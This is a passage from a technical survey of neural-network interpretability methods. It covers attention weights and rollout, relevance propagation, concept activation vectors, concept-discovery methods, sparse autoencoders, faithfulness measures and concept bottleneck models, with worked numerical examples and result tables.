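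A larger λ pushes the weights further from those of the original network. On film reviews, the second network matched the accuracy of the first with weights that differed by 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. With a larger λ, the difference reached 0.62 and the accuracy still barely changed. Alternative weights therefore exist even under the stricter rule, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the earlier method had overstated how different they could be for a given change in the predictions. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

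They also tested whether attention improved the predictions. On one news dataset, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal network, where 1 is perfect. Because the network doesn't need attention for such a task, finding other weights that give the same prediction is no evidence against attention in general. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

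In the last test, a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation used the weights. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights clearly pick out words useful for the task. But the words that help this classifier are not necessarily the ones the original network relied on, so the result is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

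Much of the dispute was about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace thought that if two very different heat maps fit the same prediction, neither can be called the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention might provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one, and that someone who wants a merely plausible explanation doesn't need it to be unique. They agreed that it is reasonable to require a faithful explanation to be unique. The two sides also agreed that the correlations were weak and that alternative weights exist, but they disagreed about how easily a network can produce such weights.

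The shuffling result seems more damaging to the case for attention as an explanation than the trained alternatives, because a second network with different attention weights may compute its output differently. Shuffling changes the weights in the original network, and if the output stays the same, a map that highlights "waste" gives a false impression of what the output depended on. The strongest reply is that shuffled weights put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. The same objection applies to images with missing pixels.

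These results are now historical, because few current systems use a recurrent encoder with one attention layer, but the explanation for the failures also applies to transformers. A word's vector already contains information from other words when it reaches the attention layer, and a transformer mixes information between tokens again in every layer.

### Tracing the weights back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this mixing in a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced one word at a time with a blank and recorded the change in the output. The classification token's attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these changes in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last.

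Their remedy, attention rollout, follows the weights back through the layers. It averages the heads in layer l into one table Wₗ and mixes in the identity matrix I, which represents the residual connection:

Aₗ = 0.5 Wₗ + 0.5 I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

The matrix product multiplies the weights along each path from the output to an input token, then sums these products over all paths to that token. Suppose the classification token gives "film" an adjusted weight of 0.4 in the second layer. In the earlier example, the adjusted weights of "film" in the first layer are 0.12 for "brilliant", 0.55 for itself and 0.33 for the full stop. The paths through "film" therefore contribute 0.05 to the score for "brilliant", 0.22 to the score for "film" and 0.13 to the score for the full stop. Rollout still scores the full stop above "brilliant" because it doesn't use the value vectors.

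In the verb task, rollout raised the last layer's correlation from 0.29 to 0.71. Attention flow, a slower alternative that treats the weights as pipes with limited capacity, reached 0.70. The improvement almost disappeared in a larger model that classifies sentence sentiment, where the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour the first tokens in models that generate text, because tokens in these models can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones. Attention sinks should make this bias worse.

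Rollout produces one map per input, so a photograph has the same map for "western grebe" as for "Laysan albatross". Researchers still use it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) chose it because it stays close to how the transformer itself routes information, while noting that rollout is not class-specific. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it to study how information spreads between features, but sensibly treats the result as a description of the attention weights and not of the exact changes in the model's vectors.

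### Adding gradients and relevance

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, made the map depend on the class. For each attention weight they compute the gradient ∇A of the class's logit and the relevance R from layer-wise relevance propagation. They then replace the tables used in rollout:

Āₗ = I + average over heads of max(0, ∇Aₗ × Rₗ)

map = the classification token's row of Ā_L × … × Ā₂ × Ā₁

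The multiplication inside the brackets is entry by entry. A large weight now counts only if its relevance is positive and increasing the weight would raise the logit. The method also rescales the relevance wherever a layer adds or multiplies two sets of activations, because contributions that nearly cancel would otherwise produce very large scores.

They tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by masking pixels and measuring the network's accuracy without retraining it. When they masked the highest-scoring pixels first, the area under the accuracy curve was 24.0 for raw attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.0 for their method, where lower is better. When they masked the lowest-scoring pixels first, the areas were 45.6, 53.1 and 54.2, where higher is better. A version of their method that used only the layer nearest the output scored 18.0 on the first test and 52.4 on the second. Most of the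 improvement over raw attention came from the gradients and relevance, and following the weights through all the layers added comparatively little.

The same group later dropped the relevance and multiplied the gradient by the attention weight itself. A method of this kind did about as well as Grad-CAM on the breast MRI scans. Both versions set negative products to zero, so they cannot show evidence against a class. The final map still leaves out much of what the feed-forward networks do.

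Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead pass relevance back through every operation in the transformer, and the attention weights become one stop on the way to the input. Standard relevance propagation has no suitable rule for the two main steps in attention. When a head multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the product's relevance to each. For the softmax, which turns the scores x into the weights s, the rule is

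relevance of score i = xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

where Rᵢ is the relevance that reached weight i. Normalization layers, which rescale each vector, pass their relevance back unchanged.

In the three-token example, suppose later layers use only the first coordinate of the output. That coordinate then has a relevance of 1.11, and the second has none. "Brilliant" contributed 0.98 of this and the full stop 0.13. AttnLRP splits each token's contribution equally between its value and its weight, so the weights of "brilliant", "film" and the full stop receive 0.49, 0 and 0.07. The softmax rule then gives their scores 0.35, 0 and −0.61. The full stop's score is negative because raising it would take weight away from "brilliant" and lower the output. A map of the weights shows the full stop as the most important token, while AttnLRP correctly counts the attention to it against the output.

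The three scores no longer add up to the relevance that entered the softmax. Achtibat and colleagues allow this because the softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from them. They report that earlier rules that forced the totals to match often gave unstable results.

They compared methods by replacing tokens or patches from most to least important, then from least to most important, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. The table shows results for a vision transformer and the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2. Higher scores are better.

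| Method | ImageNet photographs | Film reviews (Llama 2) | Next word on Wikipedia (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Earlier relevance propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Earlier relevance propagation with γ | 6.06 | — | — |
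| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout did worse than a random order on Llama 2, which is consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's warning. On photographs, nearly all of AttnLRP's lead came from the γ setting for positive contributions, which the earlier method could also use. The new rules for attention mattered more in the language model. The test replaces parts of the input without retraining, so it has the usual problem of giving the model unfamiliar inputs, and the group that ran it includes inventors of relevance propagation. But the gaps on Llama 2 are large, and producing one AttnLRP map takes about as much computation as a single backward pass.

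Transformers add information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* argues that all earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers discard the relevance that belongs to this information. An output that depends on word order would then appear to depend only on which words were present.

### Attention in current language models

Recent work on large language models often identifies which heads matter before which tokens do. Retrieval heads, for example, find a fact earlier in a long text and bring it to the place where the model needs it. If the answer repeats a word from the text, attention to that word is a good way to identify these heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that this method fails when the head transforms what it finds. A text might say that a shop opens the day after Monday, and a head that attends to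 "Monday" might raise the logit for "Tuesday". The study therefore scores each head by how much its output directly adds to the logit of the answer. This score accounts for the length and direction of the value vector, both of which a map of raw attention weights leaves out.

In models that answer questions about images, how much a head attends to the image is also an imperfect guide to its effect on the output. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) switched off all the heads and then restored them in order of importance. Recovering the model's behaviour took more heads when they were ranked by attention to the image than when they were ranked by coefficients that estimate each head's contribution to the output. The coefficients also did better than switching off one head at a time, which can miss heads that compensate for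 each other.

The weights are still useful if one knows which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, score each earlier token with a learned combination:

score of a token = Σₕ θₕ × (weight that head h gives the token)

The method learns one coefficient θₕ per head by removing parts of many texts and fitting the scores to the resulting changes in the output. Scoring a new text then requires no removals. The method did about as well as approaches that remove many parts of every text, while averaging the heads was unreliable. Attention weights in language models therefore contain a good deal of information about which tokens mattered, but identifying the heads that carried it required experiments on the model.

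*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns scores for attention heads and feed-forward layers, based on how well the model performs when only the top-scoring ones remain active. Its scores beat those from integrated gradients and AttnLRP on all ten tasks in one comparison. On a set of easy science questions, it reached 3.29, compared with 1.12 for integrated gradients and 0.99 for AttnLRP. A value of 1 corresponds to the full model's performance, so the parts it selected did better than the whole model. The method is useful for finding components that help with a task, but explaining why the full model gave a wrong answer also requires finding the components that hindered it.

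For vision transformers, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a second network to produce saliency maps that do well on deletion and insertion tests. They argue that attention-based methods can neglect the other paths through a transformer and usually give one score per patch, whereas their network scores individual pixels. Training directly on the tests requires no theory of what attention weights mean, but it also makes good results on those tests much weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the second network may have learned which removals confuse the classifier rather than which pixels it normally uses.

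## How are concepts found inside a trained network, and do they account for its output?

Heat maps, whether they come from gradients, masks or attention weights, show where the evidence is in a photograph but not which property mattered. To learn whether a bird classifier relies on the redness of a grebe's eye, researchers have to look for redness in the network's activations. They can supply examples of red eyes and search for a matching direction, or they can use an algorithm to break the activations into recurring patterns and then work out what each pattern represents.

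### Testing a concept that a person supplies

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. The user collects photographs that show a concept, such as stripes, along with random photographs, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, pointing towards the striped examples. The method leaves the network unchanged. In one test, 30 photographs per concept were enough.

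The next step is to measure how the logit of a class responds to a small move in that direction. With h for the part of the network between the chosen layer and the logit, a for the activation of image x, and v for the CAV scaled to length 1:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v

TCAV score = share of the class's images for which S(x) > 0

Suppose the layer has only two entries and the CAV for "red eye" is (0.6, 0.8). For the first of ten grebe photographs, the gradient of the grebe logit is (3, −1), so S = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0. Moving the activation by 0.1 along the CAV would raise the logit by about 0.1. Suppose the ten photographs give these values:

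1.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, −2.0, −1.5

Eight of the ten values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8, which suggests that red eyes favour the label "western grebe". But the two negative values are large enough to make the average −0.1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version of the score that uses this average, and that version would reverse the conclusion here.

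A linear classifier will also find some boundary between two sets of random photographs, so these produce CAVs too. Suppose five random CAVs score 0.1, 0.9, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 on the same ten grebes. They average 0.5, but one scores higher than "red eye". Such extreme scores are common because photographs of one species tend to have similar gradients, so moving along a CAV often raises the class score for most of them or lowers it for most of them. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a fresh batch of random photographs each time, and keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed a spurious high score for "dotted" on zebras.

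The choice of layer limits the values the TCAV score can take. If the layer feeds straight into a linear head, the gradient is the same list of weights for every photograph. S is then the same for all of them, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1, and intermediate scores require an earlier layer.

In two widely used classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, and "female" for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognize gender. Matching people's expectations or suspicions only shows that an explanation is plausible, so they also ran an experiment in which they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks without captions, where a network would stay accurate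 only if it had relied on the picture. For cabs, every network had relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less trustworthy. The TCAV scores matched both results. This is good evidence that TCAV can separate two very different sources of information, but weaker evidence that it can separate closely related concepts such as a red eye and red plumage.

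TCAV can also help diagnose errors. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm scored highly for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more serious one. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate, and the doctor advising the researchers wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight.

### What sensitivity to a direction shows

A positive S(x) means that a tiny move along the CAV would raise the logit, not that the photograph contains the concept. "Striped" could score highly for a species that never has stripes, if the logit for that species rises in that direction.

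The CAV may also differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose the first entry of an activation holds stripes plus noise, and the second holds only the noise. Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise, so a classifier trained to detect stripes learns the direction (1, −1). If the class's logit is 0.2 times the first entry plus 1 times the second, adding stripes raises the logit. But the sensitivity along (1, −1), scaled to length 1, is (0.2 − 1)/√2 = −0.57, which suggests that stripes count against the class. The second entry is a suppressor, and it causes the same problem here as suppressors do for attribution scores.

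A simpler CAV avoids the problem in this example. Subtracting the average activation of the random photographs from that of the striped ones gives (1, 0), because the noise averages out, and the sensitivity is then +0.2. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this difference of means because it gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation. They also cite a measurement that it runs about 46 times faster on average.

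A CAV can also mix several concepts. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. One network had to detect striped triangles. When colours and shapes were unrelated in the training data, only "striped" and "triangle" scored highly. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" also scored highly, because its CAV had moved closer to the one for "triangle". The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so the researchers thought it unlikely that it used red. However, this is weak evidence, because red always indicated a triangle in these pictures, so a network could count red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Recolouring the triangles would be a more direct test.

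Testing a concept in different layers can give contradictory results. In a network trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues found that "striped" favoured the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. Both results may be correct for their own layers, since layers represent different aspects of stripes. There was substantial disagreement between layers over the direction of the effect in 14% of cases on ImageNet, and an even split in only about 2%. The researchers recommend testing several layers and checking whether a CAV depends on position, because examples with stripes only on the left can produce a CAV for "stripes on the left".

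Some concepts are hard to capture with a CAV. For a network that detects melanoma, classifiers trained to separate medical concepts from random images were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the concept, instead of random images, raised this to 60–75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark corners, which have nothing to do with the disease, reached 80–90%. A TCAV score means little if its direction hardly detects the concept, so the linear classifier's accuracy is worth checking first.

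The random photographs add another source of error. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this for images, tables and text. The variance of the TCAV score doesn't always fall in the same way, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. If a photograph's sensitivity approaches zero as N grows, its sign will still be positive in about half of the runs. Averaging many runs reduces this variation, and twenty runs with 100 random photographs each give a steadier score than one run with 2,000. Averaging makes the score reproducible, but it can't separate "red" from "triangle".

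### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. ACE, a method from 2019, looks for concepts by cutting a class's photographs into segments of several sizes and clustering the segments' activations. A cluster might contain mostly wheels or mostly patches of sky. ACE then uses TCAV to score how much each cluster matters to the network's prediction of that class.

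Clustering puts each segment in a single group, even if it shows both an eye and a beak. ICE and CRAFT instead use non-negative matrix factorization, which can describe a segment as a mixture. They stack the activations as the rows of a matrix A and approximate it as

A ≈ UWᵀ, with no negative entries in U or W

Each column of W is a concept's direction, and each row of U records how much of each concept one piece of an image contains. Suppose two concepts have the directions (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1). A piece with one unit of each has the activation (2, 3, 2). Because no entry of U or W is negative, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce recognizable parts. The activations in A must also be non-negative, which rules out most vision transformers.

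ICE finds small, localized concepts. CRAFT works on crops of the photographs and, as *Sparks of Explainability* describes, can factorize again to split a concept into sub-concepts. To estimate importance, it randomly varies the strength of the concepts and calculates the share of the output's variation that each one causes, called its Sobol index. In an example from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". The two most influential concepts are "dirt", which often appears in photographs of shovels, and "ski pants", which people wear while shovelling snow. A heat map over the astronaut's legs could not have shown that the network was responding to "ski pants".

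People chose the words "dirt" and "ski pants" after looking at the crops in which each concept was strongest. The factorization returns only columns of numbers, and its formula doesn't favor columns that match words. The columns also may not be unique. Suppose every crop in the data mixes the two directions above, in proportions ranging from equal parts, (2, 3, 2), to two parts of the first and one of the second, (4, 3, 3). The algorithm could then return those two mixtures as its concepts and fit the data just as well. A column might therefore represent "eye and some beak", and naming it "eye" would be wrong. Other tools can attach words automatically, but they start from the same columns.

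A close approximation of the activations may still lose what the classifier needs. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the head multiplies its entries by 0 and 5 and adds the results, giving a logit of 5. The approximation (10, 0) is off by only 1 but changes the logit to 0, while (7, 1) is off by 3 and keeps the logit at 5. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice. They took photographs that a network had classified correctly, replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximations, and ran the head again. Accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%.

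Their method, FACE, adds the network's predictions to what the factorization must match:

minimize ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ × KL(predictions from A ‖ predictions from UWᵀ)

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge, and λ sets its weight. The divergence also limits how much the probabilities can differ. If it is 0.02, for example, the differences over all classes add up to at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. With FACE's approximations, accuracy stayed at 100% for every class tested. For photographs of rabbits, CRAFT's most important concept was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. Preserving the predictions is an improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the importance scores are right or that people will name the concepts correctly.

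A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of concepts at once and shares them across all classes. It is a small network trained to compress and rebuild the activations of a larger one:

u = ReLU(Wx + b)

x ≈ uV

Here x is an activation, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each row of V is the direction of one concept, usually called a feature. The list u has many more entries than x, but training forces nearly all of them to be zero for any given input, often by keeping only the largest 16 or 32. Each feature is meant to respond to one recognizable thing, which single neurons often fail to do. Sparse autoencoders accept negative activations, so they also work on transformers, and they have become a standard tool for studying large language models. Their features have no names either, and retraining the autoencoder can produce a partly different set.

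### Does the explanation add up to the output?

Most of these methods come with their own faithfulness test, and several of these tests adapt the deletion and insertion tests for saliency maps. Bhusal and colleagues, for example, remove concepts from the activation in order of importance and measure how fast accuracy falls, then add them to a blank activation and measure how fast accuracy recovers. FACE beat CRAFT and ICE on these tests.

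*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that deleting concepts is a poor test because nobody knows how to delete one cleanly. Setting a concept's score to zero may leave traces of it in the other concepts or damage them, and if its pixels are painted grey, it is unclear whether grey counts as absence. As with deleted pixels, the altered activation may also be unlike any that a real photograph produces. Other researchers have built models that behave differently on such unnatural inputs, which hides the models' reliance on a feature.

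Their alternative starts from what an explanation contains, namely how strongly each concept is present and how important it is. If these numbers explain the output, a person should be able to calculate the output from them. That requires a surrogate, a formula that turns the explanation into a prediction of the network's logits. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be simple, because a reader has to do the same calculation mentally, and they want it to use everything in the explanation. Their measure, called SURF, uses a weighted sum:

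predicted logit of class i = Σₖ αᵢₖ × pₖ

where pₖ is the strength of concept k in the photograph and αᵢₖ is its importance for class i. The formula suits the last step of a typical classifier, which is also a weighted sum.

SURF then compares the predictions with the network's real output over all classes, once for logits and once for probabilities:

logit error = average over classes of |real logit − predicted logit|

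probability error = ½ × Σ |real probability − predicted probability|

The probability error runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the network's logits are 4.2 for "western grebe" and 0.2 for "Laysan albatross", and the explanation predicts 4 and 3. The explanation picks the right bird and nearly matches its logit, so a measure based only on those would show little or no error. But the network gave the grebe a probability of 98%, and the explanation implies only 73%. The probability error is 0.25 and the logit error is 1.5, because the explanation misses most of what puts the grebe's logit above the albatross's.

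To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect one used the weights of the classifier's own head. The second kept the same directions but had random importances, and the third had random directions and importances. They compared SURF with the measures that came with ICE and with ConceptSHAP, a method that looks for concepts sufficient to reproduce the network's accuracy. The network was a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into the Caltech-101 categories.

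| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's measure, same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure, same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure gave a perfect score to random importances because it rebuilds the activation from the concepts and never uses the importances. It therefore can't detect whether the numbers in an explanation such as "red eye: 70%, water: 5%" are made up. ConceptSHAP's measure did even worse, rating the fully random explanation far above the perfect one. It trains a separate network with a million parameters to rebuild the activation, so its score depends heavily on how well that training goes. In the third row, random importances hardly affected agreement on the top class, so that agreement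 is not enough to judge an explanation.

SURF is bound to pass the test in the first column because it uses the same formula as the head. Its response to random importances is better evidence in its favour.

### How existing methods score

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods, with five concepts per class. Three of the methods are new here. CDISCO finds directions with a standard matrix decomposition and scores them with gradients. MCD represents each concept by several directions instead of one, and HU-MCD adds a tool that outlines objects. The table gives results for the same ResNet-50. The rank correlation compares the order of all the classes in the real and predicted outputs, and 1 means the two orders match exactly.

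| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

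CRAFT's probability error was almost the same as a fully random explanation's, 0.883. Sparse autoencoders did best by a wide margin, but they still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. On a task with many facial attributes, MCD had the smallest error and predicted 96.6% of the attributes correctly, compared with 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder. When a transformer estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's explanation was off by 3.7 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6.

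Most of the methods learn the concepts for each class only from photographs of that class, which is one reason for the poor scores. The concepts for "albatross" may therefore fit a photograph of a grebe badly, making the predicted albatross logit wrong. Adding more concepts did not reliably help CRAFT, ICE, CDISCO or ConceptSHAP, while MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off. Those two also keep a remainder that covers whatever the concepts miss, which helps the score but can't be interpreted by a reader. FACE was not in the comparison, so it is unknown whether matching the predictions would have helped it here.

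### Should the surrogate be linear?

SURF treats importances as weights in a sum, but some methods' importances were not designed for that. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variation between 0 and 1, and a user may read them only as a ranking. If an explanation gives every concept the right relative weight but predicts logits of 0.8 and 0.2 when the real ones are 8 and 2, the probability error is 0.35. A mismatch in units probably explains part of CRAFT's result, since its explanations usually predicted the right class but with far too little confidence. It can't explain everything, because rescaling all the logits by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, and CRAFT's rank correlation was only 0.07. Allowing each method one free scaling factor would show how much of the error comes from units.

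The right error measure also depends on the question being asked. An explanation of "why a grebe?" doesn't cover the albatross logit, so measuring error over all classes seems harsh on methods that explain one class at a time. But it is the right measure for a user who wants to know why the network chose a grebe over an albatross.

The linear premise seems sound for the last layer, because a more complicated surrogate would compute something the linear head doesn't. It fails for earlier layers. If a red eye or a yellow beak is each enough to raise a logit by 1, and both together also raise it by 1, no pair of weights can reproduce this, because each weight would have to be 1 and their sum would be 2. SURF would mark the true explanation, "either one is enough", as unfaithful. Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that their measure doesn't apply to intermediate layers.

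An explanation of the last layer also covers little of the network's computation, because most of it happens earlier, in the encoder. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's test has one direction per class, so for the grebe it amounts to "the photograph looks like a grebe to this network", which is completely faithful but almost useless. They therefore advise reporting SURF alongside a study of whether people understand the concepts. A bad score is more informative than a good one, because it shows that the numbers given in the explanation don't lead to the output.

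### Putting the concepts into the computation

No surrogate is needed if the network itself has to compute its output from the concepts. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built such a network in *FaCT* by inserting a sparse autoencoder at one layer of an image classifier, so that the later layers receive only what the autoencoder reconstructs from its features.

They also used an unusual kind of network made of B-cos layers, which have no added constants. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights that depends on the input:

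output = W̃(x) x

For any given photograph, several such layers in a row are equivalent to one table of weights. Each feature's contribution to a logit is its activation times its weight, summed over all positions in the image, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one photograph of a school bus, a feature for the colour yellow supplied 4.3% of the logit. Applying the same arithmetic back to the pixels also shows where in the photograph the yellow feature was active.

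Inserting the autoencoder reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 percentage points and added under 0.2 milliseconds per image. On the collection of 200 bird species, accuracy fell by less than 1 point at the two later layers tested. Some features there responded to legs or heads across many species, and others to water or branches. Someone who suspected that the classifier recognized grebes by the lake around them would look for a feature that responds to water.

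Sharing features across classes helps explain mistakes. When the model labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", features for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. CRAFT's separate explanations for the two classes each included a concept resembling "floor", but did not connect them.

Even when feature contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't predict how much the output would change if a feature were removed, because the effective weights would change too. For example, a B-cos unit multiplies its weighted sum by the cosine similarity between its inputs and weights. If it has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and both inputs are 1, the output is 1.39, and the contributions are 0.59 and 0.79. Removing the first input also lowers the cosine similarity, so the output falls by 0.75, not 0.59.

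The contributions nevertheless ranked features well. When the researchers deleted the most important features first, the logit and the accuracy fell faster if features were ranked by contribution than if they were ranked by gradients or Sobol indices. Sobol indices were at a disadvantage because, with thousands of features, there was only enough computing time to estimate them roughly. A few features were active in every photograph, and deleting them caused a sudden collapse at earlier layers. Like attention sinks, they may be essential to the computation without being evidence for any class. Ranking by contribution still did best when the researchers protected those features from deletion.

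In a user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable features were on a scale from 1 to 5, based on the ten photographs that activated each feature most. They rated FaCT's features far more interpretable than the individual channels of an ordinary B-cos network. Adding a map of the responsible pixels raised the ratings further, by about half a point for early layers. However, the chart for this comparison includes only features that scored 2.5 or less without the map, and some of those would have scored higher the second time by chance. The ratings measure whether people could find a meaning in a feature. This is closer to plausibility than to usefulness, because the volunteers did not have to predict the model's behaviour or catch its errors.

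FaCT's explanations of its own output are more faithful than a separate method's could be, but they don't apply to an ordinary network already in use. To get such explanations, a hospital would have to replace its existing network with a B-cos model that contains the autoencoder.

### Scoring the features of a language model

One natural way to explain a model without replacing it is to apply an attribution method to the features of a sparse autoencoder. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained small classifiers to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's importance to the classifiers. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 itself and measured how much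 this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

Across 116 features, the size of the SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects, depending on the classifier. The scores did not predict whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". For the classifier with a hidden layer, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input agreed much better with each other (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Scores for individual reviews predicted the direction of an effect better than scores averaged over many reviews, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

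The study shows less about SHAP than its title suggests, because it used SHAP to explain small classifiers but measured the effects in GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognize a positive review even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word, and a perfect explanation of the classifier would then fail the test. The result is better evidence against the common shortcut of training a classifier on a model's features and treating whatever the classifier relies on as the reasons for the model's output.

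Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. A simpler cause may also contribute: most features are inactive most of the time, so a feature that has just become inactive is close to its average value, and SHAP gives it a score near zero, as it would any other inactive feature.

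## Does a concept bottleneck model use its concepts as intended?

TCAV and its successors look for concepts in a network that was not trained to represent them, so the directions they find may only roughly match the concepts they are named after. A concept bottleneck model does not need this search, because its designers choose the concepts and assign a unit of the network to each. But a unit may still carry more information than its name suggests, or rely on the wrong part of the image.

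### Two steps, trained in three ways

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the network into two functions. The first, g, turns an image x into one score per concept, and the second, f, turns those scores into a label:

x → ĉ = g(x) → ŷ = f(ĉ)

To convert an ordinary network, they resize one of its layers to have as many units as there are concepts, and add a term to the training loss for each unit:

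loss = label loss + λ × Σⱼ (loss for concept j)

Joint training minimizes this whole sum, with λ setting the weight of the concept term. Sequential training first trains g to predict the concepts, then trains f on the scores g produces. Independent training trains g the same way but trains f on the concept labels that people supplied. When the model is used, f receives g's predictions under all three schemes. Every training image needs concept labels as well as a class label, but new images don't need any labels.

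Koh and colleagues tested the models on the 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with 10 graded concepts such as bone spurs. The X-ray models predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3, and the table gives their root mean square error.

| Model | Wrong bird species | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
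| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers trained to predict the same concepts from an ordinary network's activations.

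The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. In another experiment, each species had its own type of background during training and a different type during testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the joint model got 48.2% wrong. Several species share each concept, so a concept is less closely tied to any one background than a species is.

### Correcting a concept

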